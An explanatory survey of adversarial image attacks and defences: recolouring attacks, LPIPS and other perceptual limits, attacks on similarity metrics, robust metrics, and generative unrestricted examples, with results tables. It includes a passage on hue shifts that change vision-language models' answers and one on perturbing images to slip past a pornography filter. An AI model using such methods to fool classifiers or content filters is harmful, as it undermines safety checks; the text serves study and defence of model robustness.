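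The colour space also affected the results. In one example, the RGB version left bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looked realistic. For CIELUV, Laidlaw and Feizi used only 16 grid points for lightness and 32 for each of the other axes. With a finer lightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

*Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses a simpler rule with only twelve parameters. The new colour of a pixel p is Ap + b, where A is a 3-by-3 matrix and b holds three offsets. Adding the same amount to every channel brightens the image, and multiplying every channel by the same factor changes its contrast. The attacker can also divide the image into segments of similar colour and give each segment its own rule. Using more segments gives the attacker more freedom but preserves less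 of the relationship between pixels. If every pixel is its own segment, the attack becomes an ordinary additive perturbation.

### What adding and recolouring reach together

Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for greyscale images, that an attacker who may both recolour an image and add a small perturbation can reach images that neither change can produce alone (Theorem 1). The perturbation may change each pixel by up to ε₁. The recolouring, called a functional attack, may multiply every pixel by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The theorem holds for any image with a pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

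Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.8), with ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1. The attacker darkens it by 10 per cent to (0.45, 0.72) and then adds 0.03 to the first pixel, which gives (0.48, 0.72). An additive attack alone can't produce this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which is more than ε₁. Scaling alone can't produce it either, because the two pixels would need different factors, 0.96 and 0.9.

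A more flexible function could map 0.5 to 0.48 and 0.8 to 0.72, so this example depends on the rule being simple. But no function can give different values to two equal pixels. If both pixels start at 0.8, the attacker can darken them to 0.72 and then raise one to 0.75. No single colour rule can produce this result, and neither can the additive attack.

The theorem shows only that the combined attack has more images to choose from. Experiments are needed to find out whether the extra images fool a model or still look like the original. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked CIFAR-10 networks with recolouring in CIELUV, additive perturbations of up to 8/255, and stAdv's warps. TRADES, in the last row, is a form of adversarial training designed for additive perturbations.

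| Network | Unaltered | Recolouring | Additive | Warping | Recolouring and additive | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Trained on additive | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Trained on all three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

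Training on additive perturbations protected networks against recolouring slightly better than training on recolouring did. This seems to conflict with the 8.4 per cent accuracy that Hosseini and Poovendran reported for an L∞-trained model, but their attack makes much larger changes. Their hue shift can change a channel by 0.8, whereas ReColorAdv makes fairly small changes, not much larger than those an L∞-trained network is trained to resist.

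The combined attacks were far stronger than recolouring alone, partly because each component kept its full budget. Laidlaw and Feizi found that adding recolouring to an additive attack hardly increased the perceptual distance measured by LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, but they did not test this on people. Training on all three attacks at once failed almost completely. One reason may be that the combined attack is difficult to run well. Training used 100 steps per image, and the same network's accuracy fell from 8.8 to 3.6 per cent when the test attack used 300 steps instead of 100.

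Converting images to greyscale did not stop ReColorAdv, because the attack also changes lightness. A network that saw only greyscale images kept 4.1 per cent accuracy.

### Green skies and traffic lights

One objection to colour attacks is that people notice them. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that earlier colour attacks produced green skies and purple fields. How much this matters depends on the kind of similarity the attacker needs. Turning the sky green in a photograph of a ship preserves the content, but nobody would mistake the result for the original, so an attacker who has to get past a suspicious human reviewer can't use this change.

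A more serious objection is that colour sometimes determines the correct answer. If the red pixel in the earlier example belongs to a lit traffic light, a hue shift of a third changes the signal from "stop" to "go", and a model that reports a green light is correct. Shifting a ripe yellow banana towards green makes it look unripe. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because its ten classes are animals and vehicles, which come in many colours or are easy to recognise by shape. The problem is more likely to arise with ImageNet, which has classes such as "green lizard".

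*ColorBench* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) collects questions that depend on colour, including some about test-kit readings and satellite images. Removing the colour made most of the 32 vision-language models tested less accurate on most of these tasks. The exceptions were optical illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour misleads and most models did better in greyscale. A limit on colour changes may therefore keep the correct answer the same when the task is naming an animal, but not when it is reading a test strip.

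### Tighter limits on colour

ReColorAdv deals with both objections by keeping every colour close to the original. A change of at most 0.1 per channel is too small to make a vivid red light look green, though it might still matter for a task that depends on slight differences in shade.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) split the image into a greyscale channel, which holds the lightness, and two colour channels. They warp only the colour channels, so colours shift slightly in position while outlines stay fixed. People are less sensitive to distortions in colour than in brightness. In the stricter version of the attack, each pixel takes its colour from less than one pixel away along each axis, so a blue sky stays blue except perhaps at its edges.

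The stricter attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 88.8 per cent of images, and a version with no limit on distance fooled it on 98.1 per cent. Both figures exclude 1,467 of the 10,000 test images, which had too little colour to work with. Aydin and colleagues also showed 77 people pairs of images based on ten photographs and asked, with no time limit, whether the two were the same. They said yes for 87 per cent of identical pairs, 78 per cent of pairs with a colour-warped copy and 51 per cent of pairs with a stAdv copy. The colour warps were slightly visible, but much less so than stAdv's warps.

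The attack leaves the greyscale channel unchanged, so converting the image to greyscale removes the attack's changes entirely. That defence reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.7 to 86.3 per cent.

### Limits by type of object

Another approach is to allow large changes, but only where people would accept them. Unlike a face, a wall or a curtain may be almost any colour. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses a segmentation network to label the regions of an image and gives each type of region its own limit. It works in the Lab colour space, changing the a channel (green to red) and the b channel (blue to yellow) but not the lightness channel.

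| Region | Permitted colours |
|---|---|
| People | No change |
| Plants | Towards green and yellow |
| Sky and water | Towards green and blue |
| Everything else | Any |

The attack draws random colour shifts within these limits and makes them larger with each try until the label changes. The limits prevent a blue sky from turning pink, but they are loose enough that the range for sky includes distinctly greenish blues.

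The regional limits reduced ColorFool's success only slightly. It fooled ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, on 91.7 per cent of images, compared with 94.8 per cent for a version without the limits. Of the images ColorFool made against ResNet-50, 35 per cent also fooled a smaller network, ResNet-18, compared with 54 per cent for Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which changes colours everywhere, and 12 per cent for a multi-step L∞ attack.

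The evidence that ColorFool's images look natural is weak. Shamsabadi and colleagues scored them with a neural network trained to predict how people rate photographs. The images scored as well as the originals, but so did images from the version without regional limits, even though the researchers describe those images as unrealistic. The scores therefore don't show that the limits help.

Bhattad and colleagues use a colorization network that has learned which colours are plausible. Their attack reduces the photograph to its lightness channel, and the network restores colour using hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen places. The attacker adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the target label. The network also estimates how likely each colour is for each pixel. The attack starts with hints taken from the original where the network is confident, as with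 a grey road, and these keep the colour roughly right. It can change colours more freely where many are plausible, as with an umbrella.

This attack made ResNet-50 output the target label more than 99 per cent of the time. When Bhattad and colleagues removed the hints and altered the colorization network instead, the colours became unrealistic. The attack turned a grey road blue to make the classifier label a car as a tench, a kind of fish. It tinted the whole picture green to get the label "golf cart", presumably because golf carts usually appear on grass. The classifier was evidently relying on the colour of the surroundings to identify the object.

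Bhattad and colleagues also showed online workers an original and an altered image together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. With the researchers' preferred settings, workers chose the altered image 47 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a later study with stricter checks on its participants, contradicts this. It screened participants for colour blindness and asked them to rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images came from attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. One of the attacks, *Natural Color Fool* (2022), recolours each segment of an image with colours taken from real photographs of similar things.

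| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Bhattad and colleagues | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| *Natural Color Fool* | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted a gap of 0.2 between altered and original images as imperceptible, but the actual gaps were between 2.0 and 2.7. The two attacks that take account of the image's content produced more obvious changes than the uniform hue shift. However, the hue shift succeeded on only one image in seven, and these may have been images where a mild shift was enough. Attacks may also need larger changes to fool a robust network than to fool the ordinary network Bhattad and colleagues used.

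*Natural Color Fool* scored best overall on automatic measures of image quality, but people rated it worst, which is another reason to doubt the scores reported for ColorFool. People's ratings show that they could see the changes, but not that the content had changed, because nobody asked them to name the object.

The low success rate that Fazlija and colleagues found for Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shows that a random hue shift is not enough to fool every robust network. The rate is not directly comparable with Hosseini and Poovendran's earlier result on CIFAR-10, because Fazlija and colleagues used larger photographs and kept only those that the network had classified correctly with high confidence.

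### Recolouring and vision-language models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether recolouring changes a model's answers when colour should not matter. They took 493 images with questions that were not about colour and shifted the hue by a quarter, a half or three quarters of the colour wheel. They recoloured the whole image, the object that the question was about, or the largest unrelated region, which gave nine versions of each image. People removed versions that looked unnatural or had barely changed. A model passed only if it answered correctly on the original and on every recoloured version.

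| Model | Share of images passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B (best of the 32) | 86.2% |

A wrong answer on the original image also counts as a failure, so recolouring did not necessarily mislead GPT-4o on the remaining 53.8 per cent. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning suggests that some of its errors came from answering hastily rather than from failing to see the object. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The hue shifts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who searched for the worst shift could probably cause more errors.

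The exposure changes that altered some answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also apply one rule to every pixel, so newer models are still partly vulnerable to this kind of change. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) develops attacks that change the lighting of the scene, so attackers may not need to edit the image file.

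## Similarity measured by a neural network

An attacker who may shift an image, recolour it and add to its pixel values needs a separate limit for each change, such as a distance in pixels, a range of colours and a number of brightness steps. These limits have no common scale, and training against one kind of change often gives little protection against the others. If one distance matched how different two images look to people, a single limit could replace them all. Since 2019, researchers have tried to use a distance computed inside an image-recognition network for this.

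### How LPIPS compares two images

The most widely used distance of this kind is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, which Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a convolutional network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Each layer produces a grid with a list of activations at every position, which measure how strongly various patterns are present there. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger parts of objects.

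Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance as follows.

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its Euclidean length, so that its new length is 1.
3. Divide every number by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of that layer's grid. Otherwise, layers with many positions would dominate.
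4. Join the results for all layers into one long list, φ(x).
5. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a single layer has two positions with two activations each. The original image gives (3, 4) and (0, 2), and the altered one gives (4, 3) and (0, 5). After step 2, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) for the original, and (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) for the altered image. The second position contributes nothing because only the strength of the response changed there, not the mix of patterns. The first contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Dividing by the two positions and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.2.

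Researchers often compute LPIPS with AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, using five layers whose activations are never negative. The distance then cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2.

The original LPIPS also gives each kind of activation a weight. Zhang and Isola's team learned the weights from a dataset called BAPPS, in which people chose which of two distorted copies was closer to a small reference image. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the distance tracks human choices well even without them. Values from different versions of LPIPS are not on the same scale.

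### Combining transformations

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) uses LPIPS to compare attacks that apply several transformations in a row. The paper's attack can add a perturbation of up to 8/255, rotate the image by up to 7.5 degrees, shift it by up to 3.2 pixels and warp it, as stAdv does, by up to 1.6 pixels. It searches for the parameters of all the chosen transformations at once.

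Adding and warping complement each other because they work best in different parts of a picture. Suppose adding can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, and warping can shift the point each pixel is sampled from by up to 0.4 of a pixel along each axis. At an edge where the neighbouring pixel is 100 steps lighter, warping can change a pixel by 40 steps. In a flat area where neighbours differ by at most 5 steps, warping can change a pixel by only about 3, so adding can change it more. Jordan and colleagues prove that, for any image with a sufficiently flat area and a sufficiently sharp edge, combining the two can produce images that neither can produce alone.

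In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained against additive perturbations kept 38.1 per cent accuracy under an additive attack but 5.4 per cent when the attack also warped the image. A second experiment varied the attack's limits against a network trained on both additive perturbations and warping.

| Additive limit | Warp limit | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 |
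| 8/255 | None allowed | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 |

In the last row, allowing a slight warp made the additive attack stronger and also brought the images closer to the originals under LPIPS. Another test minimised LPIPS directly until the attack fooled the additively trained network on every image. The average distance was about a third smaller when the attack could warp as well as add.

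All of this evidence comes from automatic metrics. An attack that minimises LPIPS will score well on it, so the low scores do not show that people would find the images similar. The images also scored better on SSIM, which the attack did not optimise, but SSIM has errors too.

### One limit for every kind of change

Laidlaw and colleagues went further and made the distance itself the limit. LPIPS stands in for the human judgement that no attack can compute, and an adversarial example is any image x̃ for which

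F(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

The neural perceptual threat model allows any image within a set distance of the original, as measured by a neural network, however the attacker made it. It is meant to cover changes that people cannot see, so it excludes a conspicuous sticker, even one that leaves the object recognisable.

The attacker must also decide which network measures the distance. A self-bounded attack uses the network under attack, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate one, usually AlexNet. The strongest externally bounded attack reduced one perceptually trained network to 2.4 per cent accuracy, whereas none of the self-bounded attacks brought it below 39.6 per cent. This is partly because the network had trained against self-bounded attacks. A self-bounded limit also restricts the activations from which the network computes its answer, while an external limit allows changes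 that affect the target network but barely alter AlexNet's activations.

As with the Wasserstein distance, clipping cannot bring an image back within the limit, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that enforce the limit in other ways. Both maximise L, the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong label outscores the right one.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

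L(F(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten whenever a round of gradient steps ends outside the limit. After five rounds, it moves any image still outside the limit back inside.

At each step, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent seeks the small image change δ that most increases the loss L while moving the network's activations φ by no more than η. If J is the Jacobian of φ, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, the condition is ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η and the best step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L. This formula favours large pixel changes that barely affect the activations. The attack approximates this step because computing it exactly would take too long, then brings the image back within the overall limit on distance from the original.

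### Seven kinds of change, judged by people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people see by collecting about 14,000 online judgements of 2,800 pairs of images. Each pair held a photograph and a copy altered by one of seven attacks, at a small, medium or large limit. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. When the images were identical, participants said "different" 4.1 per cent of the time.

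| Attack | "Different", medium limit | "Different", large limit | Success rate, medium limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG (alters the compressed form of the image) | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
| stAdv | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| Perceptual projected | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| Lagrangian perceptual | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

Each attack's success rate was measured against networks trained to resist that attack. Both perceptual attacks had higher success rates relative to their visibility than the other five attacks.

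The LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of r = 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Even a network with random, untrained weights gave a better correlation than the L2 distance. This strongly supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but the correlation is between averages, one for each attack and limit, so it doesn't show that changes with the same LPIPS value are equally visible in different photographs. Sen and colleagues tested a network-based distance and found no threshold that separated visible from invisible changes across photographs.

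The table also shows that people noticed the Lagrangian attack's changes three times as often as the other perceptual attack's, although both had the same LPIPS limit (0.5 in the medium condition). Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Lagrangian attack as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people noticing a difference in 27 per cent of its image pairs, compared with 4.1 per cent of identical pairs.

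*RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, treats a low LPIPS score as evidence of less measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see the change. Its images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so perceptual distance varied widely between images with the same budget.

### Training against a perceptual limit

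Laidlaw and colleagues compared which images in ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) were vulnerable to L2, warping and Lagrangian perceptual attacks. The images vulnerable to the L2 and warping attacks overlapped only partly, but nearly every image vulnerable to either was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. They take this to suggest that the perceptual limit contains the other two. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack that succeeds on almost every image will overlap with any other attack, and in their main tests the Lagrangian attack left no ImageNet-100 network with more than 2.4 per cent accuracy.

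A better test is whether training against the perceptual attack also protects against the other attacks. Perceptual adversarial training alters the training images with a faster version of the Lagrangian attack. The last column below counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks, none of which was used to train the perceptually trained networks.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
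|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Most of the gain over L2 training is in accuracy against warping and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version reached 27.8 per cent accuracy against four attacks together. A network trained on whichever of those attacks was worst for each image reached 21.4 per cent and took about four times as long to train, but it was much more accurate on unaltered images (84.0 per cent compared with 71.6 per cent).

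Some of the benefit may come from the size of the image changes allowed in training. On CIFAR-10, the perceptually trained network was 64.5 per cent accurate against warps, compared with 53.9 per cent for a network trained on warps. But when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the limit in warp training, the warp-trained network's accuracy rose to 76.1 per cent. The fast training attack also has no final step to bring images back inside the LPIPS limit. When they added one, the self-bounded network's accuracy against all the CIFAR-10 attacks together fell from 21.9 to 5.8 per cent. Lowering the training limit from 0.5 to 0.4 had nearly the same effect. So the method can generalise to unseen attacks, but on CIFAR-10 this depended heavily on the choice of training limit, which no theory determines.

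### When the measuring network is wrong

Because a neural network computes LPIPS, the limit may share the weakness of the models it helps to test.

Like a norm, LPIPS can overstate the difference between two images that look alike, which excludes harmless changes, or understate the difference between two that look different, which admits visibly altered images. Most experiments have tested for overstatement.

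Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 sets of images from BAPPS on which every human judge had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. They then altered that copy slightly to make a similarity measure rank it as the more distant one. Before the changes, LPIPS with AlexNet matched the judges' choice on 11,303 sets, and plain L2 distance matched it on 9,750. Projected gradient descent, changing each value by at most about four brightness steps out of 255, reversed 78 per cent of LPIPS's correct rankings and 24 per cent of L2's, leaving LPIPS with 2,497 and L2 with 7,402. Changing a single pixel reversed 82 per cent of LPIPS's correct rankings.

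The attacker doesn't need to know which measure is in use. Ghildyal and Liu altered images to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, by warping them and then adding a perturbation. The same images reversed 43 per cent of the correct rankings made by a version based on another network, VGG, and 26 per cent of those made by SSIM.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for the L∞ changes of up to 0.05 that raised LPIPS the most. LPIPS passed 0.5, the value they took as visible to people, for nearly every ImageNet-100 image. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps. Participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed L∞ changes of only 8 steps in 39 per cent of pairs. Ghildyal and Liu's experiment is better evidence because it used smaller changes.

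The signs that the measure understates a change are less direct. One is that people noticed the Lagrangian attack's changes much more often than the projected attack's at the same limit. An optimiser that searches hard within a limit tends to find changes that the measure undercounts. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with SSIM. It used different similarity measures as the penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the SSIM version left noise along the four sides of the picture, probably because border pixels fall into fewer of SSIM's windows. The LPIPS version made large, smooth changes that resembled a shift in lighting. Wang and colleagues consider these changes invisible, and their examples do look more natural than the noise, but a viewer could also notice a change in lighting.

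### Measures built to resist attack

One remedy is to train the measure adversarially. R-LPIPS has the same form as LPIPS but learns its weights from BAPPS images altered to cause errors in its output. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that it matched human judgments about as often as LPIPS did on unaltered images and somewhat more often under attack.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS as the limit in the Lagrangian attack. The AlexNet-trained CIFAR-10 network of Laidlaw and colleagues had 9.8 per cent accuracy when LPIPS set the limit, but 0.2 per cent when R-LPIPS did. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the perceptual defence is easy to break. However, they set both limits to 0.5, and R-LPIPS stayed well below 0.5 even on images they had altered to raise it. The R-LPIPS limit therefore probably allowed larger changes.

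Another remedy is to prove that the measure is stable. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) started from DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three large vision models. Its developers tuned DreamSim on NIGHTS, a set of human choices about whole images that differ in things like pose, colour or the number of objects. DreamSim matched 96.2 per cent of the human choices, but an L2 change of 0.5 to the reference image reduced this to 46.3 per cent, and a change of 2 reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

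LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never move farther than its input did: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂. The output, called an embedding, always has length 1, and the distance between two images is d(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′). If the attacker adds δ to x, the distance changes by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(x′)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ · ‖f(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

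because f(x′) has length 1. A small L2 change therefore cannot produce a large change in distance.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the change needed to reverse a ranking. Suppose x is closer to x₁ than to x₀, and the two distances differ by M. A change of L2 size ε can shrink that gap by at most ε‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. If M is 0.1 and the embeddings of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the order.

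Making the metric provably robust reduces its accuracy, and the proofs cover only small changes. One version matched 82.9 per cent of human choices on unaltered images. The proof covered 66.4 per cent of choices for L2 changes up to 0.14, and 23.5 per cent for changes up to 0.42.

The proof also leaves a gap that better training would not close. It limits how much a small L2 change can move the distance, but it does not guarantee that a visible change will move it at all. A network that gave every image the same embedding would be 1-Lipschitz, yet it would rate a cat and a lorry as identical. The proof keeps the distance from overstating small L2 changes, but a limit on attackers mainly has to avoid understating visible ones. The guarantee also depends on L2 distance, which perceptual measures were supposed to replace.

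Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested these measures with a stronger attack and added one of their own. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and its embeddings can be used to compare pictures. The researchers retrained CLIP's image network so that an L∞ change of up to 4/255 moves the embedding as little as possible.

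They also tested a practical use, a filter for pornographic images. The filter compares a new image with 1,500 stored images and copies the label of the closest one. The attacker, who knows the network but not the stored images, alters a pornographic image by up to 8/255 to move its embedding towards those of harmless pictures. This tests whether the network understates the difference between images, since the filter fails when it rates two plainly different pictures as close.

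| Measure | Human choices matched (NIGHTS) | Same, under attack | Pornographic images caught | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| Retrained CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 92.2% | 75.0% |

The retrained model matched human choices more often than ordinary CLIP even without an attack, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training makes the network rely on meaningful features such as shape. The results were much worse on BAPPS, which uses distortions such as blur and compression. There the retrained model matched 74.0 per cent of choices without an attack and 19.0 per cent under attack. These subtle distortions are closer to what an attacker's limit has to measure.

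*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) measures image quality by comparing hand-designed maps of structure, detail, colour and texture, which a small network combines. In training, an attacker again tries to make the measure understate the difference between a distorted image and its reference. Unaltered images with known human ratings act as anchors, and the training penalises any attacked image whose score moves past the anchors on either side of it. Under attacks not used in training, the method raised the rank correlation with human ratings from between 0.30 and 0.57 to between 0.60 and 0.84, though many rankings are still wrong at the lower end.

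Researchers who design attacks have mostly responded by reporting several measures. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) lists LPIPS as one of seven measures that compare an altered image with its original. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine, on the grounds that they can give conflicting results on adversarial images and that an optimiser can exploit each of them. Reporting many measures makes it harder for an attack to score well by exploiting a weakness in one of them, but when the results conflict, a person still has to compare the images.

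## Edits made with generative models

An attacker can produce an adversarial image with a generative model, a neural network trained to make images like those in its training data. The attacker adjusts the model's internal representation of the image, or steers the generation process, and relies on the model to keep the result realistic. With a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, the attacker instead checks the image after altering it.

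### Editing an image through its code

An autoencoder is a simple model of this kind. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *SPAT*, add the perturbation to the code instead of the pixels:

find the δ that maximises L(F(D(z + δ)), y), while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The decoder and the classifier together act as one network whose input is the code z, so projected gradient descent works as before. The formula still contains a norm, which now measures the change in z, but a small change in z can alter thousands of pixels, for example by turning black hair red.

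*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes an attack that edits only the style of an image. An encoder converts the image into many grids of activations. The attack multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of each grid by factors between 1/ε and ε, then decodes the result. A penalty keeps the decoded image close to the intended edit. But Liu and colleagues used a different method, an L∞ attack with a separate budget for each image, when they came first among 1,559 teams in a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet.

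### New images with no original

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign could put stickers on an existing sign, but could also manufacture a new sign with a different font and size. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use this example to argue that an adversarial example needs no original. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and o(x) the label people give to x. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any image x in O for which

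o(x) ≠ F(x).

The definition includes no distance because there is no original image to compare with. The image only has to show the class that the attacker intended. In an additive attack, the attacker can reuse the original photograph's correct label, but a person has to look at a new image to label it.

Fazlija and colleagues define the term more narrowly, for altered copies only. The label people most often give the copy must match the original's, the model must give a different label, and people must rate altered images as about as real as unaltered ones. Song's definition does not require the attacker to hide that a computer made the image.

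Song and colleagues made their images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns a random code z and a class label into an image, and a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. Their version also trains an auxiliary classifier c, which checks that each image shows the requested class. To make an image that people see as a 3 and the classifier under attack labels 5, the attacker draws a random starting code z⁰, and searches for the z that minimises

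−log F₅(g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c₃(g(z, 3)).

Here g(z, 3) is the generated image, F₅ is the attacked classifier's confidence in "5", and c₃ is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in "3". The first term rewards confidence in "5", the wrong answer. The second keeps the code z near its random starting point, so that the search doesn't produce the same image every time. The third is meant to keep the image a picture of a 3.

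The third term relies on another neural network, which can also be wrong. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic to people, so the method needs a human check. Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image, with an "N/A" option for images that showed nothing recognisable, and used the majority label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

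| Network attacked (2018 or earlier) | Images that people gave the intended label |
|---|---|
| Digits, first certified defence | 86.6% |
| Digits, second certified defence | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarially trained | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 84.2% |
| Faces labelled male or female, adversarially trained | 91.1% |

Every image counted in the table also fooled the network. The second certified defence came with a proof covering 94.2 per cent of test digits for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The attack does not contradict that proof, because the proof does not cover digits far from the existing ones.

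The averages don't show that one digit, the 1, did poorly. Workers saw a 1 in only 48.3 per cent of the images meant as 1s in the first row, and in 57.3 per cent of those in the second. A 1 is a single stroke, so small additions probably turn it into something else more easily than they would an 8.

People could also often tell that the digits were synthetic. When workers saw a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8 per cent of the time for the first certified defence. They picked out digits altered by a projected gradient attack 92.9 per cent of the time when its budget (0.31) was large enough for it to succeed about as often as the generated digits.

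### A contest with human judges

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any image. They chose this task because people can label almost any picture reliably and models of the time could already label ordinary test images perfectly.

A submission is valid only if all the human judges agree that it unambiguously shows a bird, or all agree that it unambiguously shows a bicycle. This is stricter than Song's majority vote, under which an image could count even if two of the five workers saw something else. The attacker wins if the model confidently gives a valid image the wrong label.

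The contest rules let a model abstain on every adversarial image, but it must correctly classify at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake breaks a defence. Attackers receive the model's code and weights, the organisers publish the submitted images every week, and defenders can appeal against the judges' verdict. Half the prize money is for the first defence to survive for 90 days. A warm-up round uses three fixed attacks, including the rotation and shift attack of Engstrom and colleagues.

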